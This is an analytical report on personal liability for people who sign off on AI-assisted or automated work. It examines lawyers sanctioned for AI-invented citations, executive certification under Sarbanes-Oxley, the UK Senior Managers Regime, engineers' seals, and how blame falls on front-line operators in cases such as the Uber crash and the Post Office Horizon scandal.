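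But liability can also push professionals toward the machine. Wei and colleagues model a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque system and cannot tell whether it is right. If the doctor disagrees with a correct diagnosis, the doctor bears the full liability, *L*. If the doctor agrees with a wrong one, the manufacturer may share the liability or bear all of it, and the doctor can argue that a reasonable person would have reached the same conclusion as the system. Let *a* be the system's accuracy and *s* the share of liability that the doctor bears after agreeing with an error. The doctor's expected costs are:

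- Agreeing: (1 − *a*) × *s* × *L*
- Disagreeing: *a* × *L*

Agreeing is cheaper for the doctor whenever *a*, the probability that the system is right, is greater than *s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* is the share of liability the doctor would bear for agreeing with an error. A doctor who would bear all of it does better by agreeing with any system that is right more than half the time. If the doctor would bear only half, that threshold falls to a third. Reducing the doctor's share therefore makes agreement the cheaper choice even with less accurate systems.

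This result is theoretical, and no court has to treat agreement with AI so generously. The model also leaves out the reasons doctors usually have of their own to think a particular diagnosis right or wrong. But the temptation it describes is real, because an approver who overrides the system and turns out to be wrong has to explain that decision alone, while one who follows it can point to the system's recommendation.

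Liability can encourage approvers to refuse or follow AI recommendations, depending on which mistakes the law punishes. Under *Park*, the quality manager is liable for releasing a bad batch but not for withholding a good one, so she has a reason to refuse. A doctor can harm a patient either by treating or by failing to treat, so refusing to follow the system doesn't protect the doctor in the same way. Holding claims reviewers liable only for wrongful denials would encourage them to pay more claims, including some the insurer should reject.

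Strict liability also removes one reason for following bad advice, because approvers get no credit for having agreed with the software. A negligence rule can do the same if courts ask what the approver checked apart from the recommendation. The quality manager's evidence of care would then be the laboratory result and the batch records, and the software's "release" recommendation would count for very little.

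## What have other rules on personal sign-off achieved?

Experiments on accountability usually last minutes or months, and participants risk little. By contrast, four existing rules have attached real penalties to personal sign-off for ten years or more. They cover American lawyers' court filings, American companies' financial reports, senior managers in British finance, and engineers' drawings. None is as harsh as the strict reading of *Park*, but all four hold someone responsible for work that other people did.

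### Lawyers: a signature as a personal judgment

Lawyers must sign every paper they file in an American federal civil case. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments are based on existing law or a serious case for changing it.

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court explained why a signer cannot delegate this duty. Ray LeFlore's client had accused Marvel and others of copying a film script. When the defendants produced documents in which the client appeared to grant them the rights, LeFlore alleged forgery without enough evidence or investigation. The trial judge imposed a $100,000 sanction and eventually split it between LeFlore and his law firm.

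The Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the firm did not have to pay. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a signer cannot leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate", because by signing he assures the court that he has applied his own judgment. (John Park had relied on "dependable subordinates".) Scalia accepted that making firms pay might lead them to monitor their lawyers more closely, but thought that putting pressure directly on the signer could achieve more. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, argued that a lawyer might take more care if a mistake could cost both him and his firm, and that the trial judge was best placed to decide who should pay.

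Neither justice had evidence about which approach led to more checking. Rulemakers later mostly agreed with Marshall, and since December 1993 a firm has normally shared responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

The duty also applies to people who are not lawyers. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a client who signs a court paper must also make a reasonable inquiry. Business Guides, the client in that case, had accused a competitor of copying ten deliberate errors from its directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error. But *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure takes account of what a signer can judge. It bars courts from fining a client for a baseless legal argument if the client has a lawyer.

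### What judges thought of Rule 11

From 1983 to 1993, judges had to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation of Rule 11. The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) searched 55,328 cases in five federal districts and estimated that lawyers or judges raised the rule in 2% to 3% of them. Between 20% and 31% of the resulting rulings imposed sanctions. The median payment to an opponent ranged from $1,000 to $3,776, depending on the district.

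The researchers also surveyed every federal district judge, and more than three-quarters replied. About 41% of those who answered the question said groundless litigation had become less of a problem since 1983, while 43% saw no change. Only 23% called Rule 11 sanctions very effective against it, while 51% said the same of ruling promptly on motions to dismiss. Still, 81% thought the rule had done more good than harm.

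Lawyers also used the threat of sanctions against each other. Half the judges said a request for sanctions usually made lawyers more hostile to each other, and 95% said at least some requests were themselves groundless. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure* calls the 1983 version "unworkable".

The 1993 amendments softened Rule 11. According to a later Federal Judicial Center survey report, they made sanctions discretionary, limited their purpose to deterrence, and protected anyone who withdrew a challenged paper. A lawyer who finds a mistake after signing therefore has a reason to correct it. Under *Park*, by contrast, a quality manager who recalls a bad batch has still committed the offense.

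### Invented citations

*Mata v. Avianca* tested this old rule on work done with AI. A lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without reading the cases it cited. LoDuca was in much the same position as an approver who clicks "release", except that anyone with access to a legal database could have found the problem in minutes.

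When the other side could not find the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge found bad faith based on "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court. Conscious avoidance is close to willful blindness. The lawyers' conduct after the warning mattered more than their original mistake.

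Other courts have required less to impose sanctions. Thomson Reuters describes how a lawyer named Millan unsuccessfully challenged sanctions for filing invented citations supplied by a contract attorney. Millan stressed his good intentions and remorse. The court applied a negligence standard, replying that the test is objective and that a lawyer with "an empty head and a pure heart" is therefore still responsible. But *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts have also declined to impose sanctions where nobody had established bad faith. This is partly because some courts require bad faith when the judge, rather than an opponent, raises the issue, since the lawyer then has no protected period in which to withdraw the filing.

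People who had little time to check a document sometimes avoid sanctions for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but sanctioned only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

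### The count keeps rising

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the best-known list of these cases. It covers court decisions worldwide that found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported the list's size twice in 2025, Charlotin's page gives the figure for May 2026, and the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) recorded the figure for October.

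| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a slightly later count of 2,203 cases from a public tracker, almost certainly the same one. More than half of those cases date from 2026.

The list is still growing quickly, but its growth seems to have stopped accelerating. This is only a rough indication, because Charlotin may find and add a case well after it was decided. By Vaquill AI's count, only 587 of the 1,492 American entries involve a lawyer, while 885 involve people representing themselves. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025. There were 361 in 2026 by October 12, and at that pace there will be about 460 for the full year.

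Does this mean that sanctions don't work? The number of reported cases depends on four things:

*cases* = *A* × *e* × *m* × *d*

*A* is the number of filings written with AI, *e* is the chance that the AI puts a false citation in a filing, *m* is the chance that the signer misses it, and *d* is the chance that a judge notices the false citation and writes about it. The threat of sanctions is supposed to lower *m*, but the list shows only the product of all four.

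Known cases of US lawyers filing false citations generated by AI are on course to be about 2.2 times as numerous in 2026 as in 2025. If AI-assisted filings tripled over the same period and nothing else changed, signers would be missing about a quarter fewer false citations per AI-assisted filing, but if those filings grew by only half, signers would be missing about 50% more. Nobody has counted AI-assisted filings. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares the known cases with roughly 200 million filings, but points out that this total includes papers written without AI and that many false citations go unnoticed.

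There is better evidence on how often the AI itself produces false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the early models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. A lawyer in 2025 could therefore have checked as carefully as in 2024 and still have filed more false citations.

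The continued growth rules out the strongest claim for sanctions, that a known risk of public disgrace will make all professionals check what they sign, but it does not prove that sanctions have failed. Lawyers should be easy to deter, because they can look up a citation quickly, their opponents have good reason to look for mistakes, and a judge's criticism is usually public. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

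### Small fines, and credit for candor

Most penalties are small. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 American lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These sums mix fines with orders to pay an opponent's fees. The median is within the range the Federal Judicial Center found in the late 1980s, and prices have more than doubled since.

Courts can also impose penalties other than fines. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practicing before it for six months and fined each $2,500. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000. But enforcement is uneven. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful,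 although a dissenting judge found "an astonishing number" of bad citations.

Several courts have said they would have been more lenient with a lawyer who had admitted the mistake promptly. This encourages people to report errors, but it doesn't necessarily make them check beforehand.

Some lawyers do not check their filings properly even after a warning. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports on a lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. A judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When told that his quotations did not exist, he merely deleted the quotation marks, but the brief still misdescribed the cases. He had to pay $2,500 himself.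 The court did not sanction his firm, which had adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 people.

The second lawyer's problem, citing a real decision for something it does not say, occurs in 933 of the matters that Demir counts. A lawyer can confirm in seconds that a case exists by searching a database, but has to read the case to know whether it supports the argument.

Software can make some of this easier. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested caught 84.4% of the errors they planted, but their figures imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. A signer who trusted the system completely would be approving a second recommendation they could not explain.

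### Chief executives who certify the accounts

Unlike a lawyer, who can read every case in a brief, the chief executive of a large company cannot check every entry in its accounts. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress nevertheless passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over what it discloses.

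An officer who willfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report did not comply. The first major trial showed how hard it can be to prove this. Five former finance chiefs of HealthSouth, a hospital company, pleaded guilty in connection with a huge accounting fraud. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

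A separate section of the Act comes closer to strict liability. If misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay their bonuses and stock profits from the following 12 months. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued two former officers of Basin Water, a water-treatment company, over revenue the company had allegedly not earned. The trial judge ruled for both officers. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back, holding that the SEC could recover the pay even if someone else committed the misconduct.

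The SEC has used this power sparingly. In 2009, it brought its first case against an officer whom it had not accused of personal wrongdoing. The officer, Maynard Jenkins of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, settled for $2.8 million. In 2022, the SEC adopted a broader rule that requires listed companies themselves to recover excess pay from executives after a restatement, even if there was no misconduct.

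The pay clawback is the best existing model of a no-fault rule for people at the top. Officers must return pay they received because of wrong figures, but they get no criminal record. A comparable rule for the drug plant might take back the chief executive's bonus for cutting testing costs if the cuts led to a recall. It would be harder to apply to the quality manager, who probably has no such bonus.

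Officers who cannot check everything ask other people to sign as well. At many companies, division heads collect certifications from the managers below them, then certify their own figures to the chief executive. This can be useful because people who know the answer are asked directly and have a formal chance to object. It can also turn into paperwork. A plant manager might certify that the batch software works by relying on the quality manager's certificate, which might in turn rely on the vendor's. Each signature makes the next person more confident, even if nobody in the chain has tested anything.

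The evidence on whether certification made accounts more accurate is indirect. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their profits less through accounting adjustments but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. Those decisions can harm a company without making its accounts false. The Act also introduced a new audit regulator and stricter tests of controls, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the signatures.

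Investors had mixed reactions to an earlier SEC order that made large companies certify their accounts in the summer of 2002. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no significant effect on share prices in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that bank shares rose after certification, especially those of banks that outsiders found hard to assess. A signature may therefore be worth more where the business is opaque, although a rise in the share price shows only that investors were reassured.

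### British finance: answering for an area

In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming not to know what happened below them. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. They do not sign each decision, but a regulator can penalize them if the bank breaks a rule in their area and they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position.

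Parliament had originally gone further, passing a law in 2013 under which a senior manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could prove they had taken reasonable steps. The government abandoned this presumption in October 2015, before it took effect. It planned to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms and thought the presumption would be disproportionate for them. Lawyers had also questioned whether it was compatible with human rights law. Andrew Bailey, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime. The duty did stay the same, but the burden of proof matters when records are thin.

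The case most relevant to AI approvals involves the bank TSB. In April 2018 it moved its customers' records to a new computer platform that a sister company, SABIS, had built and would run. Many of the bank's 5.2 million customers then could not use their accounts properly, and normal service did not fully return until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing SABIS's ability to do the job or obtained enough assurance that SABIS and its subcontractors were ready.

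Abarca was at fault for accepting a supplier's assurances without making sure that somebody tested them. He did not need to understand every line of code. A quality manager who relied on a software vendor's promise about accuracy could be criticised for the same reason. But Abarca was a senior executive with authority over the supplier relationship, while the manager may never have seen the contract.

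The fine came five years after the failure, and such fines remain rare. Most evidence about the regime's effect comes from people inside it. In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behavior. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed simplifying the regime, and the Treasury said it wanted to halve the burden on firms.

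The authorities have relied on this regime for AI instead of writing a new one. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said that it did not plan extra rules for AI and that existing ones, including those on senior managers, already applied. Parliament's Treasury Committee thought this left too much unclear. In January 2026 it urged the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance a senior manager should have about an AI system that might harm customers. Banks had worked with the "reasonable steps" standard for ten years, but it was still unclear what managers should ask about a model that nobody could explain.

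### Engineers who seal a design

In most American states, an engineer must personally seal certain designs before anyone can build from them. Sealing without checking had deadly consequences in Kansas City in July 1981, when two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel and killed 114 people.

In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones. The lower walkway would then hang from the upper one instead of from the ceiling, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. Federal investigators found that even the original connections would have supported only about 60% of the load the city's building code required.

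Jack Gillum's firm was responsible for the structural engineering, and his seal was on the drawings. Daniel Duncan was the project engineer. Neither had calculated whether the connections would hold, but Duncan had assured the architects that the change was safe. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges, but the state licensing board revoked both engineers' licenses.

A Missouri appeals court upheld the decision in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The court held that an engineer may give the work to someone else but remains responsible for it, whatever the custom or commercial pressure. The board still had to show gross negligence, which the court described as "conscious indifference to a professional duty", so the standard was closer to recklessness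 than to strict liability.

The case would be a poor precedent for punishing a careful approver. A competent engineer could have found the fault with a fairly simple calculation, regardless of how the fabricator arrived at the design. Gillum resembles a quality manager who releases batches without opening the test results, not one who runs every available test and misses a fault none of them could detect.

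Licensing boards still discipline engineers for *plan stamping* (sealing work they did not supervise or properly review), which suggests that the threat of losing a license does not stop everyone. It is harder to say how many collapses the threat prevents, because buildings also have to satisfy codes and inspectors, and engineers who ignored all of these would soon struggle to get insurance.

### Checking or paperwork?

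| | US lawyers | US financial reports | UK senior managers | Engineers (Missouri case) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is accountable | The lawyer who signs, and normally the firm | Chief executive and finance chief | The manager responsible for the area | The engineer who seals the design |
| Fault needed | Usually negligence, sometimes bad faith | Knowledge for the crime, none for repaying bonuses | Failure to take reasonable steps | Gross negligence |
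| Main defense | Reasonable inquiry, or withdrawing the paper in time | Lack of knowledge, but not against repayment | Reasonable steps, which the regulator must disprove | A proper review of the design |
| Enforcement | Hundreds of AI cases, mostly with small or no fines | Rare against officers not accused of wrongdoing | Rare | Regular discipline for plan stamping |
| Evidence of effect | Judges' opinions, and counts with no total to compare them with | Studies that cannot separate certification from other reforms | Firms' own reports | Mainly individual cases |

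The size of the threatened penalty does not seem to explain much about how well sign-off rules work. Sarbanes-Oxley carries the longest prison terms of these rules, yet chief executives still depend on other people's signatures. What the signer can inspect probably matters more. A lawyer can read a cited case and an engineer can recalculate a load without knowing how the draft was produced. If a signer cannot check the work in this way, the easiest way to prepare for a later accusation is to collect assurances from other people.

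Sign-off rules also work better when somebody else will soon examine the work. Opposing lawyers often look up citations within weeks, whereas nobody found the fault in the Hyatt walkways until they fell. Early discovery makes a penalty more likely and lets people correct a mistake before it does much harm. A drug plant could imitate this by having a second laboratory test a random sample of released batches. The quality manager would then have a reason to check even if prosecutors never visited.

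A duty to take reasonable steps can lead managers to test the assurances they receive or only to collect certificates. If regulators accept a file full of certificates, managers will produce certificates. Abarca's case suggests that managers may have to show what they did to test an assurance, but we can't tell from one fine how other managers responded.

None of this is strong evidence that personal liability causes better checking. Each rule covers nearly everyone in its field, so researchers have no obvious comparison group of similar signers without liability. Even the 1993 change to Rule 11 cannot settle the argument between Scalia and Marshall, because it made law firms liable at the same time as it gave judges discretion over sanctions and let lawyers withdraw mistaken filings.

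## Who gets blamed when a system fails?

Scalia wanted to pressure the lawyer who signs, and a lawyer can at least read the brief. Many approvers have much less control over what they sign for. Critics of personal liability fear that it would mostly punish these people for failures that began higher up.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame when a highly automated system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force.

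One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They thought the system had too much water because the control room had no direct gauge of the water level and the indirect one was misleading. A presidential commission criticized the plant's management but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

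Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly the plane, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Two pilots then moved their control sticks in opposite directions, and the sticks were designed so that neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice over and was beginning to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

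Elish thinks this differs from ordinary scapegoating because it can happen without anyone setting out to blame the operator. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. A drug plant could do the same by validating its software on the assumption that a human reviews every output, so that every bad batch would count as human error.

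Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software rather than on the technicians. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already done much of their work. Operators are probably most likely to be blamed in the first days after a well-publicized disaster. Elish's article covers public perceptions of blame in a few chosen accidents, so it can't show how often courts follow those perceptions.

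Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a legal version of the argument in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. If a doctor in England follows an AI recommendation and the patient comes to harm, the patient would have to identify and prove a defect in an opaque system to sue the software company. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the relevant law. A negligence claim against the doctor is cheaper and needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer is also liable for the negligence and can pay damages.

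The doctor may not lose money, because the hospital usually pays. But the hospital's liability depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault, and that finding can damage the doctor's career. The law firm Marks & Clerk quotes a warning from Medical Protection, an organization that defends doctors, that doctors could face negligence claims for rejecting good AI advice as well as for following bad advice. These are predictions about how the law will work rather than counts of cases.

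Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many current AI safety methods similarly push responsibility down to front-line developers and users, although accidents usually have organizational causes.

### Rafaela Vasquez and the Uber crash

*How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* (Brand, 2026) begins with the death of Elaine Herzberg. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. She was one of 254 such drivers at Uber's Tempe site and had no managerial role.

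Vasquez had real control over the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. When police later tested visibility at the site, they could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. But Vasquez had spent long periods looking down, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and that she was reading Uber's work messages, according to Newsday (2023).

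The safety driver had no control over how Uber ran its tests. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. Managers seldom checked the videos of drivers, although their checks over eleven months caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones.

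The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing cause. It also described her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber should have expected it.

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons in her letter and returned the case to the first county for further review. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but no manager faced charges. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

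Vasquez was partly to blame, since any careful driver would have watched the road. The case supports Elish mainly because the people who removed the second driver and the emergency braking could also have prevented the death, yet they faced no criminal consequences.

### Mark Forkner and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided how much training pilots would need, but he did not design MCAS.

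Prosecutors accused Forkner of hiding from those officials a change that let MCAS operate at lower speeds. Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid extra training, since simulator sessions could have cost it up to $1 million per plane, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*. Prosecutors also had a 2016 message in which Forkner told a colleague he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

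In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner of four counts of wire fraud. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* reports that the evidence did not convince jurors that he knew the details of the change. Others at Boeing knew about it, but none pointed out its significance to the FAA. One juror thought the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to the magazine *Flying*.

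Reuters (2022) noted that Forkner was the only person charged over the MAX and that the Justice Department had said in 2021 that senior management did not facilitate the misconduct. Boeing paid $2.5 billion to settle the criminal case. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job and later paid $1 million to settle civil claims that he had misled investors. In November 2025 a judge dropped the revived criminal case against Boeing at the government's request, despite disagreeing with the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). The following August, Boeing admitted full responsibility in court for the second crash (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

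Forkner was acquitted because prosecutors had to prove intent. If they had needed to show only that Boeing gave the FAA incomplete information and that informing the FAA was Forkner's job, the jury would have had much less reason to acquit him. But it would have been no easier to prosecute the engineers who knew more.

### The robo-signers

In about half of American states, a lender usually has to go to court to foreclose on a home, and it needs a sworn statement from someone who knows the loan records. When millions of borrowers fell behind after 2007, mortgage companies needed huge numbers of these statements. Jeffrey Stephan, a team leader at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of their contents. That is roughly one for every minute of a normal working month, and the press called people like him *robo-signers*.

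At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared documents for lenders, temporary workers signed the name of a colleague, Linda Green. *60 Minutes* reported in 2011 that the company had picked her name because it was short and easy to spell. The documents listed her as a vice president of many banks.

Nevada brought some of the few criminal cases. In November 2011 the state's attorney general charged Gary Trafford and Gerri Sheppard, two title officers at DocX's parent company, Lender Processing Services, with 606 offenses. They had allegedly told junior staff to forge their signatures on foreclosure notices and notarize the forgeries. Tracy Lawrence, a notary who had helped expose the practice, pleaded guilty to notarizing a signature she had not witnessed, but died before she was sentenced. In 2013 a judge dismissed the charges against Trafford and Sheppard.

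But DocX's founder and president, Lorraine Brown, who had set up its signing system, pleaded guilty to a federal fraud conspiracy and received five years in prison in 2013. Her employer paid $35 million to avoid prosecution. The five largest mortgage companies had already agreed to a $25 billion civil settlement, and prosecutors charged none of their top executives over robo-signing.

The robo-signers show that junior signatories are not always scapegoats. A notary who stamps a signature she did not witness knows the stamp is false, and she doesn't have to understand any software to know it. Her low rank and the pressure to keep up are reasons for a lighter sentence, but she had a choice about what to certify.

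### The subpostmasters and Horizon

The British Post Office relies on subpostmasters, self-employed people who run local branches. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. If Horizon showed more cash than the branch held, the Post Office made the subpostmaster pay the difference. The standard contract made subpostmasters liable only for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated every shortfall as their debt. They could not see enough of the system's data to find out what had gone wrong.

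Subpostmasters were also approvers, because at the end of each accounting period they had to declare that the branch's accounts were correct. Horizon gave them no way to record a figure as disputed. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, faced shortfalls of about £36,000 that she couldn't explain, and she declared cash she did not have. The Post Office prosecuted her, and in 2008 she pleaded guilty to false accounting after it dropped a theft charge.

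Like the Nevada notary, Hamilton knew that her declaration was false. But the notary could have refused to stamp a forgery, whereas Hamilton could not produce true accounts from a system that miscounted. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. It found that the Post Office's failures to investigate or disclose Horizon's faults were so serious that the prosecutions were an affront to justice.

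Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and in 2024 Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions with a single Act. For most of this period, English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence, and the Post Office also brought most of the prosecutions.

Wyn Williams, a retired judge, leads the public inquiry. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, he found that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained "the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The volume covered the harm and compensation, and left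 until later the question of who was to blame. Paula Vennells, chief executive from 2012 to 2019, lost an official honor. Police were investigating former Post Office and Fujitsu staff but had charged nobody by the end of 2025.

Of the four scandals, Horizon most clearly fits the fear of scapegoating. An American drug company cannot prosecute its quality manager the way the Post Office prosecuted Hamilton, but it can control most of the evidence about whether its software works.

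### Whom do prosecutors charge?

Scandals attract attention because they are extreme, so they are poor evidence of how often junior people take the blame. *Jobs and Punishment* (St-Georges, Arel-Bundock and colleagues, 2023) repeats a commonly cited figure that only about a third of corporate criminal settlements led to charges against individuals, most of them in middle or low positions.

The figure comes from law professor Brandon Garrett's study of agreements in which American companies avoided a conviction, usually by paying a penalty and promising reforms. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, Garrett (2015) counted 306 such agreements from 2001 to 2014. In 104 of them (34%), prosecutors also charged a total of 414 officers and employees. For his earlier book, Garrett had found no individual charges in 201 of 303 agreements, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Corporate Criminal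 as Scapegoat*. He also gives slightly different totals for the later study there, so the proportion is more reliable than the exact counts.

The 414 people included 13 presidents, 26 chief executives, 28 chief financial officers and 59 vice presidents. If nobody appears under two titles, that is 126 people, or 30%. Most of the others were middle managers of some kind. Garrett's abstract says that "only a handful" of cases involved high-level executives, but 67 presidents, chief executives and chief financial officers are more than a handful.

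Garrett's data can't establish whether prosecutors pick on junior staff, because he did not have information on who took part in each crime and who could have stopped it. Chief executives and presidents made up 9% of the people charged, which is far more than their share of any big company's workforce, but they may have had more than 9% of the responsibility.

Garrett does identify one way lower-level employees can be scapegoated. Prosecutors often learn who was involved from the company's own investigation, and the senior people who negotiate with prosecutors may protect themselves while lower-level employees are "thrown under the bus". But in two-thirds of the agreements, no individual was charged. The scapegoat in Garrett's title is the corporation, which is punished while the guilty individuals go free.

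Public opinion may add to the pressure to name someone. In a survey experiment, St-Georges and colleagues found that Americans were much more willing to accept a settlement with a company if the managers personally involved faced charges. The number of jobs at stake made little difference. However, there is no sign that charging a junior employee instead would have satisfied the respondents.

Most defendants under the *Park* doctrine have been senior, including nearly all the drug and device officers that Daval and colleagues counted. The doctrine's focus on authority helps explain this.

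The people in the four scandals faced charges that required some kind of fault.

| Person | Position | Real control | Fault required by the charge | Those above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rafaela Vasquez | Safety driver | Could brake, but could not change the software or the crew | Negligence, then recklessness for the plea | No charges |
| Mark Forkner | Chief technical pilot | What he told the FAA, but not the design | Intent to defraud | Company settled, chief executive paid a civil penalty |
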